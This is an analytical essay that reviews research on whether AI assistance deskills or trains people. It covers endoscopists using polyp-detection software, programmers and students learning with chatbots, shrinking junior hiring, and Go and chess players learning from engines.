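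In one randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, the software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Studies of everyday practice have often found no benefit, but Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026) found one when they equipped randomly selected American veterans' hospitals with the devices, as they report in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*. Across more than 334,000 examinations, the rate rose by four percentage points at hospitals with the software and fell slightly at the others, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Many of the extra adenomas found with the software are very small, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths.

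Doctors seldom learn what they missed in a colonoscopy. A pathologist examines the growths they remove, so they find out when one was harmless, but they get no report on an adenoma they left in the bowel. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) cites an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas. Few of these are later found as cancers. In a conference study reported by HMP Global (2026), 0.21% of patients examined before the AI era developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months later. A doctor who does 500 examinations a year would have about one such patient a year, and might never hear of it. Doctors can measure their overall performance by their detection rate, but they can't learn from it which adenomas they overlooked.

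### The fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that got detection software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the examination date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

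The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% (226 of 795) before the AI software was introduced and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma after the software was introduced were 0.69 times the odds before (0.53 to 0.89).

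A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of other changes that winter. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres used the freed capacity for patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations that qualified for the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The later patients examined without AI included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases, so the adjustment may not have accounted for important differences between the patients.

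Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the colonoscope. Shorter times would have suggested that the doctors were hurrying rather than that they had become worse at recognising adenomas.

The other outcomes do not show a clear decline:

| Examinations without AI | Before the software arrived | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
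| At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The number of adenomas found per examination fell by about a fifth, but this could be chance (p = 0.071). The doctors found about as many cancers and advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) as before. Both are rare, so the study could easily have missed a real decline in detection.

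The patients examined on days with the software on should have been much like those examined on days with it off. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations (186 of 734), a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the autumn. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre took the paper to indicate that doctors still find more adenomas overall with AI, but that is true only compared with the days when the software was off.

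This could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas. A randomised trial of the same software found that it raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If it had the same effect here, the doctors' unaided rate that winter should have been about 21%, close to the 22.4% they achieved. But the figures would look the same if the doctors had become less careful on all days.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, because doctors who alternate between working with and without it do worse on the days without it. This may explain part of the benefit measured in trials, but it can't easily explain the gain in the American veterans' hospitals, because the comparison hospitals weren't using the software at all.

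The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose drop is well within chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this might be regression to the mean, since unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing has changed.

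Other doctors disagreed about what the result would mean if real. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors might be shifting their attention, for example from looking for polyps to exposing more of the lining. They considered this harmless as long as clinics preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried that doctors would wait for a box to appear instead of searching, and cited an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI. Neither letter contains new measurements. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as generating hypotheses rather than providing a definitive result.

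### Japanese and Norwegian doctors who did not get worse

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre for three years. Half the examination rooms had AI detection software, and the centre divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They used a running total to track whether the doctors got better or worse over time.

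Without the software, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, while those who had started lower stayed about the same.

An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but pointed out that the study covered one centre and some of its authors had developed the software. (It also said that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 were veterans.) Doctors may also improve over three years anyway, and without a comparison group that never used the software, we can't tell whether these doctors would have improved more without it.

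*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) points out a more troubling result in the same data, that doctors found significantly more invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI, 31 against 16. Henry and East suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so the software was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them. They thought the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. That seems plausible, but it also weakens their own study, because a hidden difference could have affected the adenoma rates as well.

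In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, took the software away again. Thirteen doctors at three clinics did 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after its removal. Seven of them had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began, and six had done more. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger:

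| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

The less experienced doctors clearly did better while they had the software, with adjusted odds 1.43 times as high (1.11 to 1.84). Most of the gain they seemed to keep afterwards came from a change in who did the examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase, so doctors who had found more polyps all along did most of them. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for who did each examination, the odds after removal were 1.03 times those at the start (0.79 to 1.34) for the less experienced doctors and 0.93 times (0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced ones. Three of the six experienced doctors found polyps more often than before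 and three less often.

This is evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one, because the range for experienced doctors extends to a fall of about five percentage points. The measure also differed from the Polish one. Doctors estimated the size of each polyp by eye, no pathologist had to confirm that it was an adenoma, and smaller growths didn't count. If the Polish doctors had mainly missed tiny adenomas, the Norwegian measure would not have detected the same problem.

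The less experienced doctors were still learning, too. Their last phase came on average about 17 months after their first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software and found its sound signal especially disturbing. If they largely ignored the boxes, they had little chance to become dependent on them.

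### Trainees who learned with the software

Orzeszko and colleagues studied six new endoscopists in Poland. Three had trained with AI and three without, each doing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then looked at the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did independently and without AI. The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained group also found sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%.

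This is the opposite of never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues think the trainees learned to inspect the bowel thoroughly from the software's frequent alerts, including the false ones. This is plausible, because a box around an overlooked polyp immediately shows a trainee the miss, which is feedback that colonoscopy normally lacks.

The result is less certain than the 6,000 examinations suggest, because the study compared only three doctors with three others. The six had various mentors, and nobody had data on how well they detected adenomas during training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If new doctors' rates have a standard deviation of about six percentage points, two groups of three would often differ by five points by chance.

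According to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, an editorial on the American veterans' study warned that the software might become a crutch that hides trainees' weaknesses until somebody removes it. The Polish trainees don't show this, but there were only six of them, too few to dismiss the concern.

### Whether the results can be reconciled

Lost skill is probably the least likely explanation for the fall in adenoma detection in Poland. The doctors had decades of experience, and they stayed in regular practice, doing nearly half their examinations without AI in the second period (648, compared with 795 in the first). It would be surprising if they had lost a fifth of their ability to find patients with adenomas after a few months of working partly with AI.

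They may instead have made less effort on the days when the software was off. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated without it, a habit related to automation bias. Pedersen and colleagues add that such an effect could disappear after the software is removed, which would explain why they didn't find it in Norway. This explanation fits the Japanese doctors less well, because they also switched between working with and without AI and did not get worse. Perhaps they were more alert to the software's risks because their centre was helping to develop it.

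Differences between the patients could explain much of the fall without any change in the doctors, especially given the low detection rate on the days with AI. Chance alone is a poor explanation, since it would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons, but it could have exaggerated a smaller real difference. I think the figures fit a mixture of changed patients, luck and perhaps reduced effort better than a rapid loss of skill.

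Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without the software in a random order. But if skill does fade, doctors who had the software first would carry the loss into the period without it, making the two periods harder to compare. A better design would randomly assign some doctors to use the software and others to continue without it for at least a year. Both groups would do regular examinations without AI, and then the first group would stop using the software.

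The timing would help to separate the explanations. A change in the patients should affect both groups. If doctors make less effort when the tool is off, their unaided rate should fall soon after the tool is introduced and recover soon after it is removed. If they are losing skill, the rate should fall gradually and take longer to recover. The researchers would need to record withdrawal times, and a second doctor should repeat the examination in some patients to show what the first one missed.

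Such a trial would need about 3,400 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%. In practice it would need more, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. A cheaper test would show doctors the same recorded examinations before and after a year with AI. This would remove the differences between patients, but it would test only whether doctors recognise a growth on the screen, not whether they steer the camera well enough to find it.

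### What the European society recommends

In December 2025, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published training guidance, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. They found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence, so they relied on expert opinion. At least 90% of those who voted agreed with each of the six statements.

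They recommend that doctors become competent at ordinary endoscopy before using AI, learn the basics of how it works, and practise with approved systems. Training should cover how people trust AI too much or too little, and teach doctors not to rely on it exclusively. Clinics should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce the software, and consider removing it if it does harm.

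Mori and colleagues make no recommendation on whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after learning the basic skills, because the evidence is too limited. They also don't set a practice floor (here, a minimum number of recent examinations without AI). Both letters about the Polish study had proposed regular sessions with the software off, and Kopylov co-wrote one of them.

Monitoring can reveal a loss of unaided skill only if doctors sometimes work without AI, because the detection rate otherwise measures the doctor and the software together. Mori and colleagues suggest that a period without AI might be needed for a neutral check. That period would have to be long to assess an individual doctor, because someone whose true detection rate is 28% can easily score anywhere between 19% and 37% over 100 examinations. To have an 80% chance of noticing a six-point fall in one doctor's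 rate, a clinic would need about 800 unaided examinations from before it adopted the software and another 800 from afterwards.

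## Programmers who learn their trade with AI

Endoscopists who trained with detection software still had to steer the camera and judge what the software marked. But a coding assistant can do a beginner's whole task, so a beginner could produce working programs for years without learning to write one. That would be never-skilling, and because the programs work, an employer might not notice it for a long time.

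### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code for making a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Everyone had instructions and could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. The researchers told them to work as fast as they could and gave them up to 35 minutes. Everyone then had to take a quiz on Trio without AI.

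The people with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the AI users scored about a quarter lower. They spent about 23 minutes on the programs and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

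The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors while they worked, compared with one for AI users. Some errors came from misunderstanding Trio, and to fix them people had to work out how it behaved. This fits the argument in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) that people develop an ability by attempting, failing and revising, and can't get it from looking at finished work. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by type of question, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

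They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
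| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people who used the assistant to understand Trio averaged about 69%, much the same as the people without AI. The 12 who left the coding or debugging to it averaged about 33%. Those who asked only about concepts took less than three minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything.

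These results don't show that AI does no harm if people ask it good questions, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more able or more curious to begin with. The more curious half of the people without AI would presumably have scored above 67% too.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years. The experiment shows what happens when working programmers pick up a new tool in an hour, for a flat fee and with no need to use it again. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with coding agents, which require less of the programmer than a chat window does. They also struggled to get people to work without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of those who were supposed to do without it used it anyway.

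*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 programming students that helps to distinguish never-skilling from skill decay. Students with AI wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69% for those without it, but recalled less of it immediately afterwards. The gap was the same 48 hours later, so the AI users had learned less in the first place rather than forgotten it faster. Of the 29 students with AI, 12 couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the other 26.

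### Giving up sooner

Learners also need to keep going when they get stuck. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few minutes of AI help makes people quicker to give up. In the first of three experiments, American adults worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar with all the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. There was no penalty for skipping a problem or getting it wrong.

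These are the results for the final three problems in each experiment:

| Experiment | Solved after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Difference (d) | Skipped after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI. Exclusions therefore removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on easy problems before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the gap in skipping was small enough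 to be due to chance.

Most people in the second experiment said they had used the AI to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by the group without AI. People who had the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, although they had no more help than the group without it. Having an assistant they didn't use can't have taught them fractions, so they must have been better or more determined from the start, even though the short pretest didn't detect it. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

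The drop probably reflects less effort and less practice on the earlier problems, since people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Similarly, the Polish endoscopists may have tried less hard on days when their software was off. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take. They tested people immediately, so they can't tell whether the effect lasts until the next day. If it does, it would matter most to beginners, who have to work through many errors before they become competent.

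### Pupils and support agents

Longer studies come from outside programming. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils practising mathematics. One group used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a tutoring version that gave hints and was prepared with teachers' input, and a third had only the usual materials. Compared with the third group, practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. In an exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Pupils who had used the tutor largely avoided this harm, but they made no gain in the exam comparable to their lead in practice.

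The chatbot also got the answer right only 51% of the time, and pupils copied its mistakes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. A more accurate model might not prevent the harm, since Liu and colleagues' assistant had the correct solutions and people still did worse afterwards.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese pupils for 30 months and compared those who started using AI at different times. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework 30% faster, but within six months their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The full loss in entrance exams appeared only after about two years. Pupils decided for themselves when to start, so something else may have changed at the same time. If the estimates are right, teachers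 who judged pupils by their homework would have thought they were improving.

A study of customer support found a much more encouraging result. A software company gave its agents an AI that suggested replies during customer chats, and economists found that the agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. New agents who had the AI from the start were as fast after two months as agents without it were after eight to ten months.

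The system occasionally broke down for minutes or hours, and the agents had to manage alone. During these breakdowns, agents who had used the AI for three months handled chats faster than they had before they got it, so that improvement was not purely dependence on the AI. Agents who had used it for only a month worked at about their old speed. The agents who improved had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the beginning, while those who had mostly ignored them were no quicker during a breakdown.

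This is the best evidence that people can learn a job from an AI while doing it, but it isn't very precise. Breakdowns were rare and didn't happen at random. Agents' gains in speed even looked larger during breakdowns than when the AI was working, which suggests the customers or their problems differed at those times. The economists could also measure only the length of these chats, not whether the agent solved the problem.

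The most skilled agents gained no speed from the AI, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, similarly found that customers' ratings rose most for the weakest agents and fell for the best ones. It left long-term learning to future research.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from whether people could still use AI when they took the test. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled studies of programming and found significant gains in learning only where students could use AI in the assessment. Those gains reflect what the student and the tool did together, as the Finnish accountants' tax returns did.

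But some people who learn with AI do better even when they no longer have it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave some students an AI assistant during a study session and then tested everyone without it. Those who had used AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, and some of that lead remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares this experiment with several others, reports that students gained most when they had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when it was taken away. The students again chose how to use the assistant, but the same pattern has appeared in several experiments, and the Turkish experiment randomly assigned pupils to receive hints or answers.

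The support agents, however, learned most when they copied the AI most. Copying may teach more in their job. An agent who sends a suggested reply practises saying what a skilled colleague would say, and sees within a minute how the customer reacts. A programmer who pastes in code that runs the first time learns that it works, but not whether they could have written it or would have noticed if it were wrong. The agents also had months to learn and decided for themselves what to send, following only a little over a third of the AI's suggestions.

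So the danger to beginners seems greatest when the AI does the part of the task they were supposed to learn. A teacher can design a tool that holds back the answer, but a junior programmer with a deadline can usually get the answer from an AI. Knowing the risk may not be enough to stop them. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a later study of on-demand help in which students said they understood that overusing the AI would hurt their learning, but used it anyway when they got stuck. They were still behind weeks after the training ended.

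### Fewer junior jobs

Even somebody who would learn well with AI needs a job to learn in. A company pays a junior programmer a salary, and training the junior takes up some of a senior colleague's time. The company may get little back for several years, and by then the junior may have left for a competitor. If AI can do the junior's work more cheaply, each company saves money by hiring only seniors, although every company relies on somebody having trained those seniors. Fewer beginners would also mean fewer chances of producing an outstanding programmer.

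Entry-level hiring has weakened. Advertisements for beginner software developers fell 27% in four years, while pay for senior developers rose sharply, according to figures from the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code cited in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that American software listings rose 15% and young developers' employment fell 20%. Senior and AI-related jobs led the recovery in listings.

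The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations that AI can affect heavily, such as software development and customer service, employment was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no widespread job loss across the economy.

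It is less clear how much of this AI caused. Interest rates began to rise in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back, so any comparison that starts in 2022 starts near the top of a boom. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates affect employment generally but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their November 2025 version, which put the gap at 16%, found a similar pattern outside technology firms. It also found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates the work rather than assists people.

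These are good reasons to think AI is part of the cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. They note that the gap shrinks when they allow for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that national surveys show a weaker pattern than the payroll records. But for the supply of future experts, the cause matters less than how long the decline lasts. A slump caused by interest rates should end when companies start hiring again, whereas AI is likely to keep taking over more of the work that juniors do.

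The jump in senior pay might correct the problem, because it makes training a junior more valuable. But a company can't be sure of keeping the people it trains, and it may expect AI to do senior programmers' work too by the time the junior is ready.

### The comparison with compilers

Many programmers answer that writing code line by line is becoming obsolete, as writing machine code did after compilers arrived. Compilers are programs that translate a more readable language into instructions for a particular machine. Most programmers today couldn't write those instructions well, and hardly anyone thinks software suffered as a result. On this view, beginners should learn to specify what a program must do and to review what the AI produces.

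Companies seem to need more code review when their programmers use AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools. With AI agents, programmers produced more code, but reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, so much of the gain in coding never became finished software.

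The comparison is weak because programmers rarely have to read what a compiler produces. A programming language has defined rules, and if a compiler breaks them, someone can fix the fault once for everybody. A request in English leaves much unspecified, so an AI can satisfy it with code that works today but fails when two customers pay at the same moment. Somebody has to find the problem by reading the code or devising a test that exposes it. Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind the other participants on questions about finding faults in code.

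Writing a specification may also depend on the old skill of writing code. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of one programmer working with AI in an established company, stresses careful specification. It also cites interviews and observations of 20 programmers, who worked fastest with an AI assistant when they already knew how to break the task into small, familiar steps. People may have to write a lot of code before they can do that.

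The central question is whether someone can become a good reviewer without first having been a reasonably good programmer. Not all music critics play the violin, but an editor who had never written a paragraph would be unusual. These experiments don't settle the question because no participants were trained in specification and review for long enough.

A fair test would randomly assign beginners to learn either mainly by writing code or mainly by specifying and reviewing code that an AI writes. After a year or more, both groups would write specifications for unfamiliar problems and review the same AI-written programs, in which researchers had planted faults. Some of these should be faults that the AI's own checks miss, since a company still needs a person to find those. If the group that learned by specifying and reviewing found as many faults as the other group, and its specifications led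 to equally reliable software, the comparison with compilers would look much stronger.

Companies could get weaker evidence sooner by planting faults in code due for review and recording who finds them. They could compare 2026 graduates, who had ChatGPT for nearly all of a four-year degree, with colleagues who learned to program a few years earlier. They would have to allow for the difference in experience, and for the possibility that companies now hire fewer junior programmers and choose unusually good ones.

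## Go and chess after machines surpassed people

Machines have outperformed people at chess and Go for longer than in almost any other expert field. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, in 2016. People still play both games extremely well, and Go players even seem to have improved. This makes Go the strongest counterexample to the idea that people lose a skill once machines surpass them. But a professional Go player would be cheating if they let an AI choose their moves in a tournament, whereas a junior programmer can hand a whole task to an AI.

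In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They try to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by enclosing it completely.

### Professional moves before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They scored the moves with KataGo, a free program that is much stronger than any person. For each position, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move actually played and after the move the program preferred:

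loss from a move = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move

The quality of professional Go moves stayed roughly flat from 1950 to 2016 and then rose. The plateau is remarkable because professionals studied the game for a living throughout those 66 years.

The rise could have come from players memorising the program's openings. To test this, Shin and colleagues identified where each game departed from the sequences in earlier games. New moves became more common after AlphaGo and became associated with better decisions. The researchers also examined moves that differed from the program's choice. According to the essayist Karlsson, about 40% of the improvement came from moves players could have memorised from the AI and 60% from moves that differed from the AI's.

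This makes pure memorisation unlikely, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a player can also memorise the program's second choice. The study also scored only the first 60 moves of each game, while professional games often run past 200. Players can prepare openings at home far more easily than the fighting that follows.

TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a blogger who competes at Go and uses AI to review games, disputes the conclusion altogether in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* and thinks the study's own data point to a minimal effect on how well people play. One reason to take this seriously is that a small early advantage may be worth a lot to KataGo but very little to a person, who will probably make bigger mistakes later. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) similarly argues that evaluations by chess programs, known as engines, often have limited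 practical value, because a player has to find a precise series of good moves to benefit from them. So the evidence for better openings is good, but it's less clear how much stronger professionals have become over a whole game.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, played three games against the Go program KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in an interview in *go lives* that professionals who get the same head start against another strong program lose about 90% of the time. Morse thought Shin was better than KataGo at working out a sequence move by move, but much worse at judging which of the resulting positions was best.

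The conditions favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to the Yangcheng Evening News's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). Morse also suspected that the organisers had turned down KataGo's special settings for handicap games. In *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee told Kim that he had lost to an AI even with a two-stone handicap, and had barely won when it had a 20-second limit and he had unlimited time. Jang (2026) reported in the Korean *Financial News* that in September 2026 Lee called the gap between himself and Shin "heaven and earth". But Lee retired in 2019, so this isn't a fair comparison between generations.

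Improvement is harder to measure in chess, because players' ratings are relative. Under the usual Elo system,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

Ratings measure only how players compare with one another. If everybody improved or declined equally, nobody's rating would change. To detect such a change, researchers need an outside standard like the one KataGo provides for Go.

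*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) studies what happened after September 2020, when the free engine Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. Engines had been stronger than people for years, but players still sometimes doubted the engines' judgement of slow, strategic positions. The new version removed almost all of that doubt, and players preparing for games began trying to understand the engine instead of questioning it. Because the pandemic had interrupted tournaments when the new version was released, its effect on the standard of play is hard to isolate. Chess is therefore better evidence that human skill can survive decades of machine superiority than that machines improve it.

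### More feedback, and no help during the game

A Go player always learned who won, but not which of a hundred or more moves had decided the game. Players reviewed their games with opponents and teachers, who had mostly learned the same openings and could hold the same mistaken beliefs about them.

Results alone would have corrected those beliefs very slowly. If an opening sequence gave one side a 52% chance of winning instead of 50%, it would take about 4,900 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) draws on nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, and a sequence that appeared in 3% of them would have turned up only about 2,100 times. This may be how a tradition with excellent teachers, fierce competition and a clear result to every game could keep inferior openings for so long.

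A program gives its estimate for every move within seconds. KataGo is particularly useful because it estimates the lead in points, which is how people judge the game. Morse described studying by predicting, for example, that a different move would be worth half a point more, and then checking. If KataGo rates the move three points lower, he tries to work out why. He used to need stronger players to answer such questions, and would probably have had to go to Asia to find enough of them.

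The timing also suggests that feedback mattered. AlphaGo's games had been public since 2016, but players could not use the program to analyze their own moves. Karlsson notes that play began to improve about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, around the time the free program Leela Zero appeared. Players could then build tools that displayed the moves a program was considering. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, similarly concluded that people seemed to learn from observing an AI's reasoning process. The 18-month delay could also just be the time players needed to absorb new ideas, so this evidence is not conclusive.

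Tournament rules require people to play unaided, so every serious game is both practice and a public test of what the player can do without the machine. Players who rely on KataGo at home instead of thinking for themselves soon do worse in tournaments. The Finnish accountants, by contrast, could rely on their software for years before anybody asked them to work without it.

Paid work rarely offers this protection. Spectators want to watch people play Go, but most clients want a correct tax return and don't care who calculated it. A firm that banned the software could lose business to one that didn't. Even in Go, the rule protects practice only where organisers can enforce it. Morse viewed AI favourably except when players used it to cheat.

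The feedback is also unusually trustworthy. The rules of Go define exactly who has won, so a program can check its judgement by playing millions of games against itself. An AI that reviews a doctor's diagnosis has no comparable way to find out what was wrong with the patient. If the AI is mistaken, a doctor who studies its corrections will learn the mistake.

### Whether players understand the moves they copy

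Someone who has only memorised an opening is in trouble when the opponent plays something else, so it is hard to pass off memorisation as understanding at a high level. Shin's match against KataGo happened to test whether he understood the openings he had studied. In the first game, KataGo played such an unusual third move that Shin said it had wiped out everything he had prepared. According to the Yangcheng Evening News, he still made no outright mistakes in the opening, but his lead shrank and a slip at move 90 led to his defeat.

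In the second game Shin chose a long, complicated sequence that fills up a corner. Morse said he played it perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers beforehand. Memorising them was sensible, since the sequence used up space on the board while he was still ahead. But Shin evidently does more than recite KataGo's moves. In commentaries on his own games he has sometimes rejected its recommendation as an error and explained which move he thinks is correct.

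Choi and colleagues found that the strongest tenth of professionals adopted the new openings more than the weakest tenth. They argue that a program doesn't explain its moves, so players need a lot of skill to understand them and continue correctly. That is plausible, but stronger players may also have more time and reason to memorise. Shin spends more than ten hours a day with AI, according to the Yangcheng Evening News, and his moves match its suggestions 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. This doesn't show how much he copies, because a better player would find more of the best moves anyway.

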